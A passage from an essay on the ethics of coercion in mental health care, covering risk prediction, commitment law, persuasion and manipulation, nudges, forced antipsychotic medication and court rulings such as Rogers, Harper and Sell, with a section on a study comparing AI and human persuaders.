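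Machine-learning models can analyze thousands of factors at once, and the early results were encouraging, but Teismann and colleagues conclude that the models still cannot predict precisely which patients will attempt suicide, or when. They may be more useful for deciding which groups should get extra services.

A doctor deciding whether to admit someone tonight needs a prediction for the next few days, which is harder still because very few people in any group will die in so short a time. Teismann and colleagues used the sensitivity and specificity from the 2016 meta-analysis to estimate the number of false alarms for each correct prediction among patients who had just left hospital. They estimated about 77 over a year, 220 over a month and 4,600 over a single day.

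The last figure is easy to misuse. It comes from a model that assumes an assessment is no more accurate about tomorrow than about the next five years. That may be true of a checklist that counts past suicide attempts and diagnoses, but a nurse who finds a patient tying a noose has much more specific evidence. The published studies may also count some successes as failures. If staff kept a high-risk patient alive by watching her closely, she appears in the data as a false positive.

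Violence can be easier to predict, mainly where it is common. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed instruments for predicting violence and other offending, using 73 samples with 24,827 people. Typically, 41% of the people whom the violence instruments rated as moderate or high risk went on to be violent, far more than the 4% in the example. But many people in the review were prisoners or patients in secure hospitals, and nearly a quarter of everyone in it offended during follow-up. A court should expect a much lower rate than 41% for a man with no history of violence.

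Health authorities have begun to abandon suicide prediction. England's guideline on self-harm tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports similar advice in Australia and New Zealand. It adds that English clinicians must still write a "risk formulation" based on much the same information, which may help explain why the old assessments persist. English clinicians will soon have to reconcile the guideline with a statute that requires them to consider the likelihood of harm. They could do so by describing what the patient has said and done, without assigning the patient to a risk category.

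Nielssen and colleagues recommend offering every patient a good standard of care instead of trying to pick out those who will die. This works for follow-up visits and safety plans, which do little harm to people who turn out not to need them, but no hospital could detain every patient as a precaution. Another approach is to assess how severe a person's suicidal thoughts and plans are now, and to act if the threat is plausible and grave, even though nobody can quantify it. Doctors treat chest pain similarly, but most people with chest pain agree to the tests, and a night on a heart monitor is a much smaller imposition than a month on a locked ward.

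### Dangerous people without a diagnosis

Suppose a second, equally accurate test flags 206 heavy drinkers with no psychiatric diagnosis, 8 of whom will also commit serious violence this year. Commitment laws generally let the state detain dangerous people with a mental illness before they have committed any crime, but not the drinkers. George Szmukler, the psychiatrist who distinguished a person's will from his preferences, has long argued that this is discrimination, because a diagnosis cannot justify treating one group worse if the risk is the same.

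Detaining people with mental illness also does little for public safety overall. Fazel and Martin Grann estimated in 2006 that people with severe mental illness were responsible for about one in twenty violent crimes in Sweden.

According to Szmukler's objection, the state could consistently either detain anyone who is dangerous enough, with or without a diagnosis, or detain nobody preventively for being a danger to others. In 2006, he and the lawyer John Dawson proposed a single law for all treatment without consent, whether for physical or mental illness, with lack of capacity as the test. Northern Ireland passed a law based on this idea in 2016.

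One reply is that the drinkers are responsible for what they do. The state can threaten them with prison and leave them to choose, but a man who believes his neighbour is poisoning him may not be able to respond to a threat. This is a good reason to treat him differently from the drinkers, though it depends on his inability to decide, not on his diagnosis. In the London study described earlier, about one in seven detained patients had the capacity to decide about treatment, and the reply does not obviously apply to them. To the extent that the reply succeeds, it supports a rule much like Szmukler's.

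Defenders of the present laws also say that hospitals can treat the cause of a patient's violence, whereas locking up a drinker only postpones the violence. But treatment would help some drinkers too, and the law usually lets them refuse it. A patient who is capable of deciding about treatment can fairly object to being denied the same right.

A third reply is that states already detain some people without a psychiatric diagnosis because of what they might do. Judges refuse bail to defendants who seem dangerous, and health officials can quarantine someone with an infectious disease. But the defendant already faces a criminal charge. Quarantine is the closer comparison, but it applies to anyone who carries the infection, and a laboratory test for infection is usually far more accurate than a prediction of violence.

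The most practical drawback of Szmukler's position is that someone may die if the state has to wait for a crime. But threatening people is often a crime. When Addington's mother asked the court to commit him, the police had already arrested him for threatening her. In a criminal trial, the state would have had to prove the threat beyond reasonable doubt, and any sentence for the misdemeanour would have had an end date. Commitment required less proof and had no end date. Burger's answer was that Addington's doctors would keep reviewing him, so Addington's protection depended on how seriously they did it.

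A bank can protect the partner's half of the savings without prediction or diagnosis by requiring two signatures for any large payment from a joint account.

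## Persuading without manipulating

If the harm is serious enough to act on, the helper still has to choose how to act. The mildest method is persuasion, about the transfer or about the medication the man has refused. But people often call much rougher methods persuasion too.

### From advice to force

In 2008 George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked the pressures that clinicians put on reluctant patients, from the mildest to the harshest. In the man's case they might look like this:

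1. Persuasion: his psychiatrist explains why she thinks he is manic, what the drug does and what side effects it has, and he can dispute any of it.
2. Leverage in the relationship: she says she has gone out of her way for him and will be very disappointed if he refuses.
3. Inducement: his partner promises to meet the stranger and hear about the business if he takes the tablets for two weeks.
4. Threat: the psychiatrist says she will not sign the sick note that protects his job unless he takes them.
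5. Compulsion: nurses hold him down and inject the drug.

Szmukler (2015), in *Compulsion and "coercion" in mental health care*, defines compulsion as using force to make a person accept treatment they have refused. Compulsion needs the strongest justification because it bypasses the person's choice entirely.

The psychiatrist's act first changes morally when she stops explaining the drug and starts talking about her disappointment, which is no evidence that the drug will help the patient. Clinicians disagree about how much this matters. *Persuasion or coercion?* quotes one psychiatrist who described leverage as part of a bond of mutual respect, and another who called it coercion because the doctor plays on the patient's trust.

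The step from an inducement to a threat is a bigger one. Szmukler and Appelbaum distinguished the two using the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's idea of a moral baseline, meaning how one person ought to treat the other anyway. A threat would leave the man worse off than the baseline if he refused, but an inducement would not. His partner has no duty to meet the stranger, so promising to do it is an inducement. The psychiatrist owes him an honest sick note, so threatening not to sign it is a threat. Wertheimer thought a threat coerces someone only if it leaves him no reasonable alternative to complying, as the prospect of losing his job might.

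The baseline is harder to establish within a family. *Strategies to promote treatment compliance*, an interview study with relatives of people with serious mental health conditions, found that inducements and threats are harder to tell apart when relatives make them. Suppose the man's partner says, "If you send that money, I'm leaving." People are entitled to leave a marriage, so this may be only a warning. But if spouses owe each other support during an illness, the statement is closer to a threat.

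*When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* argues that looking only at what people say is a mistake. In its hypothetical case, a psychiatrist advises Alex, who has schizophrenia, to stay in hospital. She has no legal grounds to keep him, but a guard is sitting outside the door and a bench in the corner looks like the one staff once strapped him to. Alex agrees to stay because he expects staff to use force if he refuses. In a second version, he meets a friendly nurse and sits in an ordinary consulting room. The psychiatrist gives her advice in the same words, and Alex agrees because he thinks she may be right.

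Under the article's definition, a proposal coerces someone if he justifiably believes that refusing will leave him worse off than he is entitled to be, and understandably sees no reasonable alternative. Alex's belief is false, but the bench and the guard justify it. A delusion that the psychiatrist would signal strangers to attack him would not be justified. The definition implies that she can coerce him without meaning to, though the article allows that she might not be to blame. Even if this isn't coercion, his agreement is poor evidence that he wants to stay. She could get better evidence by telling him that he is free to go.

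Such misunderstandings seem to be common. The article cites a study of 100 people recently admitted to hospital in South London, in which two-thirds of the voluntary patients were unsure whether they could leave. In two other studies, nurses said they had used only persuasion in more than half of the cases that patients had reported as coercion. *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* describes research in ten countries which found that professionals often used informal coercion even though they objected to it in theory.

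### Three definitions of manipulation

Persuasion can go wrong without any threat. In *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion*, some staff in child and adolescent psychiatry described repeating their arguments over time to wear down a patient's resistance. Repeating an argument adds no new reason, so if it works, it probably works by tiring the patient out.

Cholbi (2016) points out that Mill's ban on compelling people for their own good could forbid either restricting their liberty or influencing them by non-rational means. On the second reading, manipulation can be wrong even when it leaves people free to do as they like. Philosophers have given three main accounts of what manipulation is.

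Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning, which is a problem for the account that says it bypasses reasoning, as a subliminal advertisement is supposed to. Suppose the partner falsely tells the man that the stranger has a criminal record, and he cancels the transfer. The partner has manipulated him, even though he reasoned perfectly well from what he was told.

Another account treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. This covers the lie about the criminal record and frightening the man more than the partner thinks the danger warrants. It does not obviously cover a partner who sulks for three days until the man gives in, because he may know exactly what his partner is doing and cancel the transfer just to get some peace.

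On the third account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, which fits sulking well. But in Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses a planted handkerchief to make Othello believe his wife is unfaithful. Iago puts little pressure on Othello, and often pretends to be reluctant to say anything.

We could call influence manipulative if it fits any of the three accounts, and that may be good enough for a helper. But this combined definition doesn't explain what lying and sulking have in common, or how much pressure is too much. A definition that refers to the influencer's motives or standards is also hard to apply to software.

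### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Even honest reasons can be unwelcome. The main example in Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) is a father, Peter, whose daughter Claire has been accepted to law schools and philosophy PhD programmes. She has a month to decide, but Peter doubts that she will think it through properly, so he immediately presents her with salary figures, placement data and testimonials to make her choose law. He is not open to changing his mind.

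Tsai argues that this is paternalistic, even if Peter's figures are correct, because it meets three conditions. Peter acts because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence for her own good. He conveys that distrust to her. He also intrudes on her thinking before she has had a chance to think the matter through herself, which makes the decision less her own.

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, replies that all three conditions come in degrees. Anyone who tries to persuade another person must think that person has missed something, and this much distrust is harmless. In his view, Peter goes wrong by bringing so much material so soon, presenting it with such certainty, and refusing to listen to Claire in return. If Peter had pointed out one article Claire might have missed and asked what she thought of it, he would still have been trying to persuade her, but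 she would have had little to complain about.

This seems right, and it leaves most of Tsai's criticism of Peter intact. Other critics disagree with Tsai about what the wrong is. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. That would explain why the same folder of statistics would be fine if Claire had asked for it. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic in the same way as interfering with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge.

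Galley also argues that keeping quiet can be paternalistic. In his example, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation meets a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He says nothing because he assumes she can't follow the arguments he is about to give his audience. Galley thinks this treats her as a thing to be managed. His argument concerns moral and political beliefs, and he doesn't object to keeping quiet for other reasons, such as being in a hurry. But the point applies to the manic man too. A partner who quietly moves the money because "there's no talking to him" may be right, but should usually have tried talking to him first.

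Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, makes a broader case against persuasion. It covers beliefs that a person maintains largely for personal reasons, such as keeping friends or a good opinion of himself, but which he or his circle also take as proof of his good judgement. Marshall thinks many political beliefs are like this. The man's belief in the stranger's business might be too, if it makes him feel generous and shrewd. Marshall argues that someone who wants to change such a belief has three options:

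1. She can ignore what the belief does for him, which is insensitive.
2. She can mention it openly ("you only believe in this because it makes you feel important"), which is insulting.
3. She can work around it without telling him, for example by praising his generosity to make him more receptive, which is manipulative.

Marshall's main example of manipulation is a canvassing technique that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied. Canvassers listen without judging, exchange personal stories with voters, and encourage them to draw their own conclusions. These conversations usually last about ten minutes and can reduce prejudice against transgender people for months. Marshall objects that the canvassers seem open-minded but have a fixed goal, and that they never disclose their training in how stories lower people's defences. He thinks persuasion is objectionably manipulative, at least on the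 face of it, if it misleads people and treats them as psychological subjects instead of fellow reasoners.

Marshall calls himself "pro-persuasion" and argues only for a presumption against persuading people, which other considerations can outweigh. He thinks the objection can disappear between people who love or trust each other and have corrected each other's mistakes before. That may describe the man and his partner, at least before this episode.

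Marshall's list seems to leave out an option. The partner could say, "I can see that you want to give someone a start. Could you do that with £500?" This acknowledges the plan's personal value to him without making any claim about why he believes in the business. It would work less well if all he valued was being right about the stranger.

### How well the milder methods work

A gentle method is an alternative to force only if it has some chance of working. One of the gentlest is a nudge, which presents a choice differently without removing any options or making them much more expensive. For example, the bank could pre-tick a box that delays large payments for three days, and let customers untick it.

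In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (corrected from 0.45). If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person who received a nudge did better than about 67% of those who did not. But journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data to allow for this and found an average of 0.04, with a plausible range of zero to 0.14. An average of 0.04 would reduce the 67% to about 52%. They titled their paper *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, but they also found that effects varied between studies, so some nudges may work well.

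Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem by obtaining the full records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges increased the behaviour they were meant to encourage by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in comparable academic papers. In a very large trial that Katherine Milkman and colleagues published in 2024, text reminders increased uptake of COVID boosters by about one percentage point.

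An effect of that size is valuable to a government that can text millions of people for almost nothing, but it is little help to the man's partner. Nudges probably work best on people who don't care much either way, and a man who is delighted with his plan would untick the box in seconds.

Clinicians have tried longer conversations. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks open questions to draw out a person's own reasons for changing, instead of giving arguments. Adherence therapy and the earlier compliance therapy use similar methods to discuss a patient's doubts about medication. In an early trial from 1998 with 74 psychiatric inpatients, Roisin Kemp and colleagues found that compliance therapy improved insight and cooperation with treatment over 18 months.

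Later trials were mostly disappointing:

- In 2003 Colm O'Donnell and colleagues compared compliance therapy with ordinary counselling in 56 people with schizophrenia, and found no advantage after a year.
- In 2006 Richard Gray and colleagues gave 409 people with schizophrenia in four European cities up to eight sessions of either adherence therapy or health education. After a year the groups did not differ in quality of life or in taking their medication.
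- In 2013 Emile Barkhof and colleagues tested motivational interviewing on 114 people with schizophrenia who had relapsed after not taking their medication. It improved adherence no more than health education did.

A 2016 meta-analysis of six trials, also led by Gray, found that adherence therapy improved symptoms but not adherence or attitudes to medication. This is puzzling, since the therapy was supposed to reduce symptoms by getting people to take their drugs. The comparisons with health education also don't show whether both treatments helped a little.

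Most of these patients had schizophrenia, and someone in acute mania might find it even harder to sit through eight sessions. Some staff in *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion* said that trying to persuade an acutely ill patient wastes precious time. But the trials don't justify moving automatically from persuasion to force. A patient who listens to eight sessions and still refuses may have understood everything, so medicating them without consent needs a separate justification.

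Motivational interviewing also resembles the canvassers' technique. A counsellor who wants a patient to take medication may encourage every remark in its favour and not respond to his doubts. She can avoid most of Marshall's objection by telling the patient at the start what she hopes he will decide and treating his doubts as seriously as his remarks in favour.

### AI against expert persuaders

Conversation can be much more effective in other settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something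 non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

The human persuaders had strong incentives. All but the randomly chosen members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The AI systems still did better than every group:

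| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

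The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. This shows that volume and speed matter together, but not that the number of claims alone made the difference, because the restriction changed both length and speed.

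When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were strangers to their persuaders and had chosen to take part in online surveys. A psychiatrist or spouse has a history with the person, which could make persuasion easier or much harder.

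### Does effectiveness make persuasion less respectful?

A method of persuasion can be hard to resist without being disrespectful. Suppose the man's partner finds proof that the stranger's business does not exist. That proof would change almost anyone's mind, but it would be strange to call showing it to him manipulation, because he would be responding to the fact that matters most.

A better question is whether a method of persuasion would work just as well for a false claim. In the experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. So people responded to what looked like evidence, but they could not tell good evidence from bad. Much the same is probably true when people persuade each other.

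So persuasion is not less respectful just because it is effective. Lying to the man would be no less disrespectful if it were done badly. But an effective method does more damage when its claims are wrong, so whoever uses it has a greater duty to check them and to give him time to check them too. Since his thoughts are already racing, the partner would do better to show him two documents and wait for his answer than to send him 37 claims in 15 minutes.

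The stranger is also trying to persuade the man, and may be less careful. The effects of persuasion fade, but that doesn't help much, because the stranger only needs him to agree until the transfer goes through.

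## Changing a person's mind by medical treatment without consent

Suppose the man has read the documents and listened to his psychiatrist but still refuses the medication. The bank can hold his transfer without changing how he thinks. If his psychiatrist gives him an antipsychotic against his will, she hopes he will stop wanting to make the transfer. Doctors use antipsychotics for acute mania as well as schizophrenia, though most of the long-term evidence concerns schizophrenia.

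### What antipsychotic drugs do

Most antipsychotics block receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In 2003 the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed that dopamine helps make things seem important, and that in psychosis the brain releases it at the wrong moments, so that a stranger's glance feels full of meaning. The person then forms a delusion to make sense of the feeling. In Kapur's view, a drug dampens the feeling but does not remove the belief, which the patient has to work his way out of over the following weeks. Some patients say that an idea has stopped bothering them even though they still think it is true.

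A goal based on a delusion can therefore fade before the delusion does. A woman who wants to move house because she believes her neighbours are poisoning her may still believe it after a month on an antipsychotic, but no longer care enough to move. Kapur suspected that these drugs dampen ordinary desires in the same way.

Correll (2025) wrote *Do antipsychotics work in people with schizophrenia?* to answer critics who say they don't. In the 105 trials he cites, about 50% of people with acute schizophrenia improved on a drug and 30% improved on a placebo, so about 20 of every 100 people treated improve because of the drug. A 2011 analysis of 68 trials by Andrea Cipriani and colleagues found a short-term effect of similar size in mania.

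The drugs do better at preventing relapse. In 2012 Stefan Leucht and colleagues combined 65 trials in which people whose schizophrenia had stabilised either stayed on an antipsychotic or switched to a placebo. Within about a year, 27% of those on a drug had relapsed, compared with 64% on a placebo. An update by Anna Ceraso and colleagues in 2020 found almost the same gap, 24% against 61%. Doctors therefore have to treat about three people for a year to prevent one relapse, whereas by Correll's figures they have to give statins to 25 people to prevent one major cardiovascular event.

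That is a strong result, but it supports compulsory treatment less strongly than voluntary treatment. On the 2012 figures, 27 of every 100 people would relapse even on the drug, and 36 would stay well without it. The drug would prevent a relapse in the other 37. All 100 would risk side effects, and nobody can tell in advance who the 37 are.

The size of the benefit is also less certain than the two analyses suggest. The review *Definitions and drivers of relapse in patients with schizophrenia* notes that nearly every trial in one of Leucht's meta-analyses defined relapse differently. Critics suspect that stopping a drug suddenly causes some of the relapses on placebo, although Correll reports that the speed of withdrawal made no difference. For people recovering from a first episode, one study in *Guidelines for Discontinuation of Antipsychotics in Patients Who Recover From First-Episode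 Schizophrenia* found a smaller gap, in which 46% relapsed on a drug and 62% on a placebo.

In 2023 Joanna Moncrieff, a prominent critic of long-term antipsychotic treatment, published a trial of slow withdrawal with 253 people in England who had schizophrenia or repeated psychosis. After two years, those who had gradually cut their dose were functioning no better socially than those who had stayed on it. In the first group 25% had had a severe relapse, compared with 13% in the second.

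People in drug trials have generally agreed to take part, so the trials show what the drugs do for willing patients. Tom Burns and colleagues tested compulsion itself in 2013, with 336 people with psychosis who were leaving English hospitals. Half went onto orders that required them to keep up treatment for months, and half onto a much shorter form of supervised leave. In both groups, 36% were back in hospital within a year. This gives a reason to doubt that a long order adds much. But since both groups were under compulsion, the trial doesn't show that injecting someone in a crisis achieves nothing.

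Older antipsychotics often cause muscle spasms, tremor and unbearable restlessness, and some patients develop involuntary movements that can be permanent. Many newer ones cause weight gain and raise the risk of diabetes and heart disease. Some drugs of both kinds impair sexual function. Correll also reports that people with schizophrenia who took antipsychotics were 29% less likely to die during the studies than those who did not. These studies were not randomised, so the people who kept taking medication may have been healthier or better supported to begin with.

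Antipsychotic drugs don't work well enough for about 20% of people in a first episode of schizophrenia and 40% of those who have had several. Forcing these people to take the drugs harms them and brings little benefit. A compulsory treatment order should therefore include a date by which doctors must show that the drug is helping.

### Rogers, Harper and Sell

American courts have authorised forced medication to carry out what a patient would have wanted, to prevent danger, and to make a criminal trial possible. A case can meet the legal test for one of these purposes but not for the others.

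In 1975, seven patients at Boston State Hospital sued over forced medication and seclusion in what became *Rogers v. Okin*. The trial judge held that the hospital had to presume committed patients competent until a court found otherwise. Confining someone therefore did not entitle doctors to medicate him, except in an emergency. After several appeals, the highest court in Massachusetts settled the question under state law in 1983. If a judge finds that a patient cannot decide about antipsychotics, the judge has to work out what the patient would choose if he were competent. The evidence includes his stated preferences, his religious beliefs, the effect on his family, the likely side effects, and his prognosis with and without the drug.

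This comes close to treating someone according to his considered goal. If the manic man had said when well that he would rather go through an episode than take olanzapine again, a Massachusetts judge could refuse the order even if every doctor on the ward recommended it.

English law gives less protection. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, if a patient is detained for assessment or treatment, doctors can generally medicate him for three months without a second opinion, even if he has capacity and refuses.

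Walter Harper, a prisoner in Washington State, took antipsychotics voluntarily and then stopped. Prison doctors medicated him by force under a policy that required approval from a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official, none of them then involved in his treatment. The state's highest court ruled that forced medication required a judge to find "clear, cogent, and convincing" evidence that the drug was necessary and effective for a compelling state interest. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Washington v. Harper* (1990). It held that a prison may forcibly medicate a seriously mentally ill inmate if he is a danger to himself or others and the treatment is in his medical interest, and that an internal committee, rather than a judge, can approve it.

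The ruling did not require a finding that Harper lacked capacity, so it permits hard paternalism where the danger is only to the prisoner himself. LSU Law Center's *Right To Refuse Medical Care* points out that the ruling left the prisoner's protection to the integrity of the prison psychiatrist. Three dissenting justices thought the committee could not be impartial because its members worked in the same institution as the doctors whose decisions they reviewed.

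Charles Sell was a dentist in Missouri with a delusional disorder, whom prosecutors had charged with insurance fraud. He was unfit to stand trial and refused the drugs that might have made him fit. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a court may order medication for this purpose only if four conditions are met:

1. The government has an important interest in the trial, which usually means that the alleged crime is serious. The interest is weaker if the defendant is likely to spend a long time in hospital anyway, or has already spent a long time in custody.
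2. The drug is substantially likely to make him fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would stop him helping his lawyer.
3. No less intrusive treatment is likely to achieve much the same result.
4. The drug is medically appropriate for him.

Only the last condition concerns Sell's health. It stops the state from giving a defendant a drug that is bad for him just to get a trial, but it does not authorise anyone to inject a drug because it is good for him. *Sell* would not authorise treating a woman with a tormenting delusion who has stolen a sandwich, even if treatment might transform her life. A man facing twenty years in prison may be much worse off, by his own standards, if a drug makes him well enough for trial. The Court told judges to consider first whether danger or the patient's own health would justify the medication, because if either does, they need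 not consider the trial.

The statistics on these patients have the same limitation. Correll cites a study of 3,166 people in California's forensic hospitals, most of them with schizophrenia or a related illness, of whom 86.5% became fit to stand trial. He presents this as a benefit of antipsychotics, but 98.8% were taking the drugs when they left, so there were almost no untreated patients to compare them with. Fitness for trial is also the court's goal, and may not have been the patient's.

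*Sell* does not apply to the manic man because he has not been charged with a crime. *Harper* covers prisoners, and it also requires danger. A doctor who wants to treat him for his own good needs an argument like the one the Massachusetts judges accepted, that the treatment would carry out his own wishes.

### Restoring a person's goals or replacing them

Many psychiatrists would say that medication restores the person. For twenty years the man wanted to keep his house, then he fell ill and wanted to give the money away. On this view, the illness has already changed his mind without his consent, and the drug only reverses that change.

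The objection is that giving a patient a drug does not show which goals are really his. The drug blocks dopamine receptors, and the people around him then decide which of the resulting wishes count as healthy. They will say he has recovered if he leaves hospital cautious with money, but may blame the illness if he leaves indifferent to his marriage. His own opinion will not settle the matter, since the treatment will have helped to form it.

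A psychiatrist can partly answer this by writing down, before the first dose, what she expects the man to want when he is well. She could also record her evidence, such as his mortgage payments, his messages to his partner, and perhaps an old wish to help someone start a business. If he later wants quite different things, her claim to have restored him was wrong.

She should also check what else changes. Treatment that restores him should remove the goals that depended on the illness and leave the others alone. If he no longer wants to fund the business but has also stopped caring about his partner, his work and food, the drug has dulled his motivation in general, and she should lower the dose or try another drug. It matters, too, whether he can explain the change by identifying a mistake ("I thought I couldn't lose") or only reports a lack of interest ("I can't be bothered").

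These checks require an earlier self for comparison. A woman of 45 might have believed since she was 17 that she is a prophet, and built her friendships, work and daily routine around that belief. A drug that removes the belief cannot return her to an earlier adult life without it, because she never had one. She may still be better off. But whoever treats her against her will should admit to replacing her goals, and would need to show that the new life is better by some standard she accepts. The Parkinson's patient who chose to be manic shows that people do not always prefer the state their doctors think healthier.

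The restoration argument also stops applying once the man can make the decision again. If he then refuses further tablets, his doctors can no longer say that they are giving him back his judgement. This is awkward because the best evidence for antipsychotics comes from that stage. The relapse trials studied people who had already stabilised, many of whom could probably decide for themselves. About one person in five improves because of the drug in the acute phase, when the argument for compulsion is strongest, while the drug prevents a relapse for about one in three in the following year, when the argument is weakest.

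A self-binding directive could justify continuing the man's treatment if, when well, he had asked doctors to do so even if he later refused it. Without one, doctors who insist on maintenance treatment for a capable patient must appeal to hard paternalism or to the protection of other people.

### Is a drug worse than a change of surroundings?

Some people would accept a freeze on the man's account, or even a locked ward, but object to the drug because it acts directly on his brain. The philosopher Neil Levy challenged this distinction in *Neuroethics* (2007). He drew on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook because he cannot remember them. Levy argued that if the notebook serves as Otto's memory, tearing out a page is as serious as erasing a memory, other things being equal.

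Levy called this the parity principle. He also gave a weaker version that does not depend on notebooks being part of anyone's mind. On that version, any feature that makes a change to the brain objectionable counts equally against a change to the person's surroundings. Someone who opposes a drug therefore has to say which feature they object to, such as secrecy or permanence, and check whether the alternative has it too.

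Nurses could make the manic man sleep by injecting a sedative or by keeping him in a dark, quiet room without his phone for three nights. Both would alter his brain, and he has agreed to neither. On Levy's view, the injection is worse than the dark room only if it does something worse to him.

Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel thought it usually does. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), they argued that the law protects people's bodies much better than their minds, and proposed a right to mental self-determination, with criminal penalties for serious violations. They distinguished influences that reach a person through his senses from those that act on his brain directly. A person can usually notice a sight or an argument, think about it and resist it to some extent, whereas a drug changes him without giving him that chance. The man in the dark room can still plan what to tell his lawyer,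 which he can't do after the injection.

Changing a person's surroundings is not always better than acting directly on the brain. Months of solitary confinement affect a prisoner through his senses, yet he cannot reason his way out of the damage. A drug can also increase a person's control, as when it quiets voices that have drowned out everything else. Levy seems right that an influence is not morally different just because it acts inside the skull. But Bublitz and Merkel are right that it matters whether an influence bypasses a person's control, and forced medication does this more often than a locked door does. A helper comparing the two should ask how far the person can notice the influence, resist it, and return to his earlier state when it stops.

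Thomas Douglas, who defended a harder capacity test for refusing treatment than for accepting it, has applied similar reasoning to convicted criminals. His argument, in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention* (2014), goes roughly like this:

1. The state may imprison serious offenders without their consent.
2. Prison severely restricts their freedom to move about and to see other people.
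3. If a crime can cost someone that much freedom, it could also cost him some of his protection against bodily interference, unless the right to bodily integrity is special in some way.
4. The usual attempts to show that it is special fail.
5. Therefore some compulsory medical treatment of offenders may be permissible.

Douglas did not claim that any existing drug is safe and effective enough to justify compulsion. But the argument is a problem for anyone who would imprison a person for ten years yet would never force them to have a monthly injection, since many prisoners might choose the injection.

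An obvious reply is that prison leaves a man free to think his sentence is unjust, even if it changes him in other ways. Bennett's point about opacity supports this reply, because a court can lock someone up without considering how his desires work. The reply is strong against a drug that makes prisoners docile, but weaker against one that only reduces an urge to attack people, if such a drug exists. Douglas's argument also depends on the offender having lost his usual protection through something he did, so it gives no reason to medicate the manic man.

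### Drugs to reduce sexual drive

Some prisons in England and Wales offer medication to people convicted of sexual offences. Newspapers call it chemical castration, although many of the men take SSRIs, antidepressants that can reduce intrusive sexual thoughts. Others take anti-androgens, which lower testosterone or block its effects. The programme, which began at Whatton prison in 2009, is voluntary. A prisoner can stop at any time, and no court or parole board can require him to take part.

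In May 2025 an official review of sentencing recommended expanding the programme, and the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she was exploring whether to make the drugs mandatory for some offenders. In September her successor, David Lammy, announced that a pilot in the south-west would expand north on a voluntary basis to cover 20 prisons and about 6,400 offenders, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government to expand chemical castration trial for sex offenders*.

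Progress has been slower than that suggests. The Guardian's *Thousands of sex offenders in England and Wales could get chemical castration* (2026) reported in August that voluntary treatment could start to be offered widely in December 2028. Digi24's *Castrarea chimică voluntară pentru infractori sexuali*, a Romanian summary of the same story, adds that the pilot will grow from 10 prisons to 20 this November and that ministers are reconsidering whether to make treatment compulsory at all. Singapore's home affairs minister said in September that his country might consider such treatment if evidence showed that it reduced crime (Lok, 2026, *What is chemical castration?*).

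The British evidence does not yet show that. In *Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction*, Winder, Grubin and colleagues (2026) review 16 years of the programme, which several of them helped to run or evaluate. In the latest evaluation, prisoners filled in a questionnaire about sexual compulsivity, scored from 10 to 40. Over three months, average scores fell by 29.5% among men on anti-androgens and 31.4% among men on SSRIs, but did not change significantly in an unmedicated comparison group. The scores of about 38% of the medicated men fell from above the programme's threshold to below it.

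Winder and colleagues advise caution because the study was small and had neither random assignment nor a matched comparison group. The scores are the prisoners' own reports, and a man who hopes for parole has a reason to say that his urges have faded. The scores also measure arousal, whereas some men commit sexual offences out of a desire for power or control. Doctors had prescribed SSRIs and the stronger drugs for different problems, so the figures do not compare them fairly. But if the milder SSRIs work about as well for some men, a court that applied *Sell*'s requirement of the least intrusive treatment could hardly order those men to take the stronger drugs.

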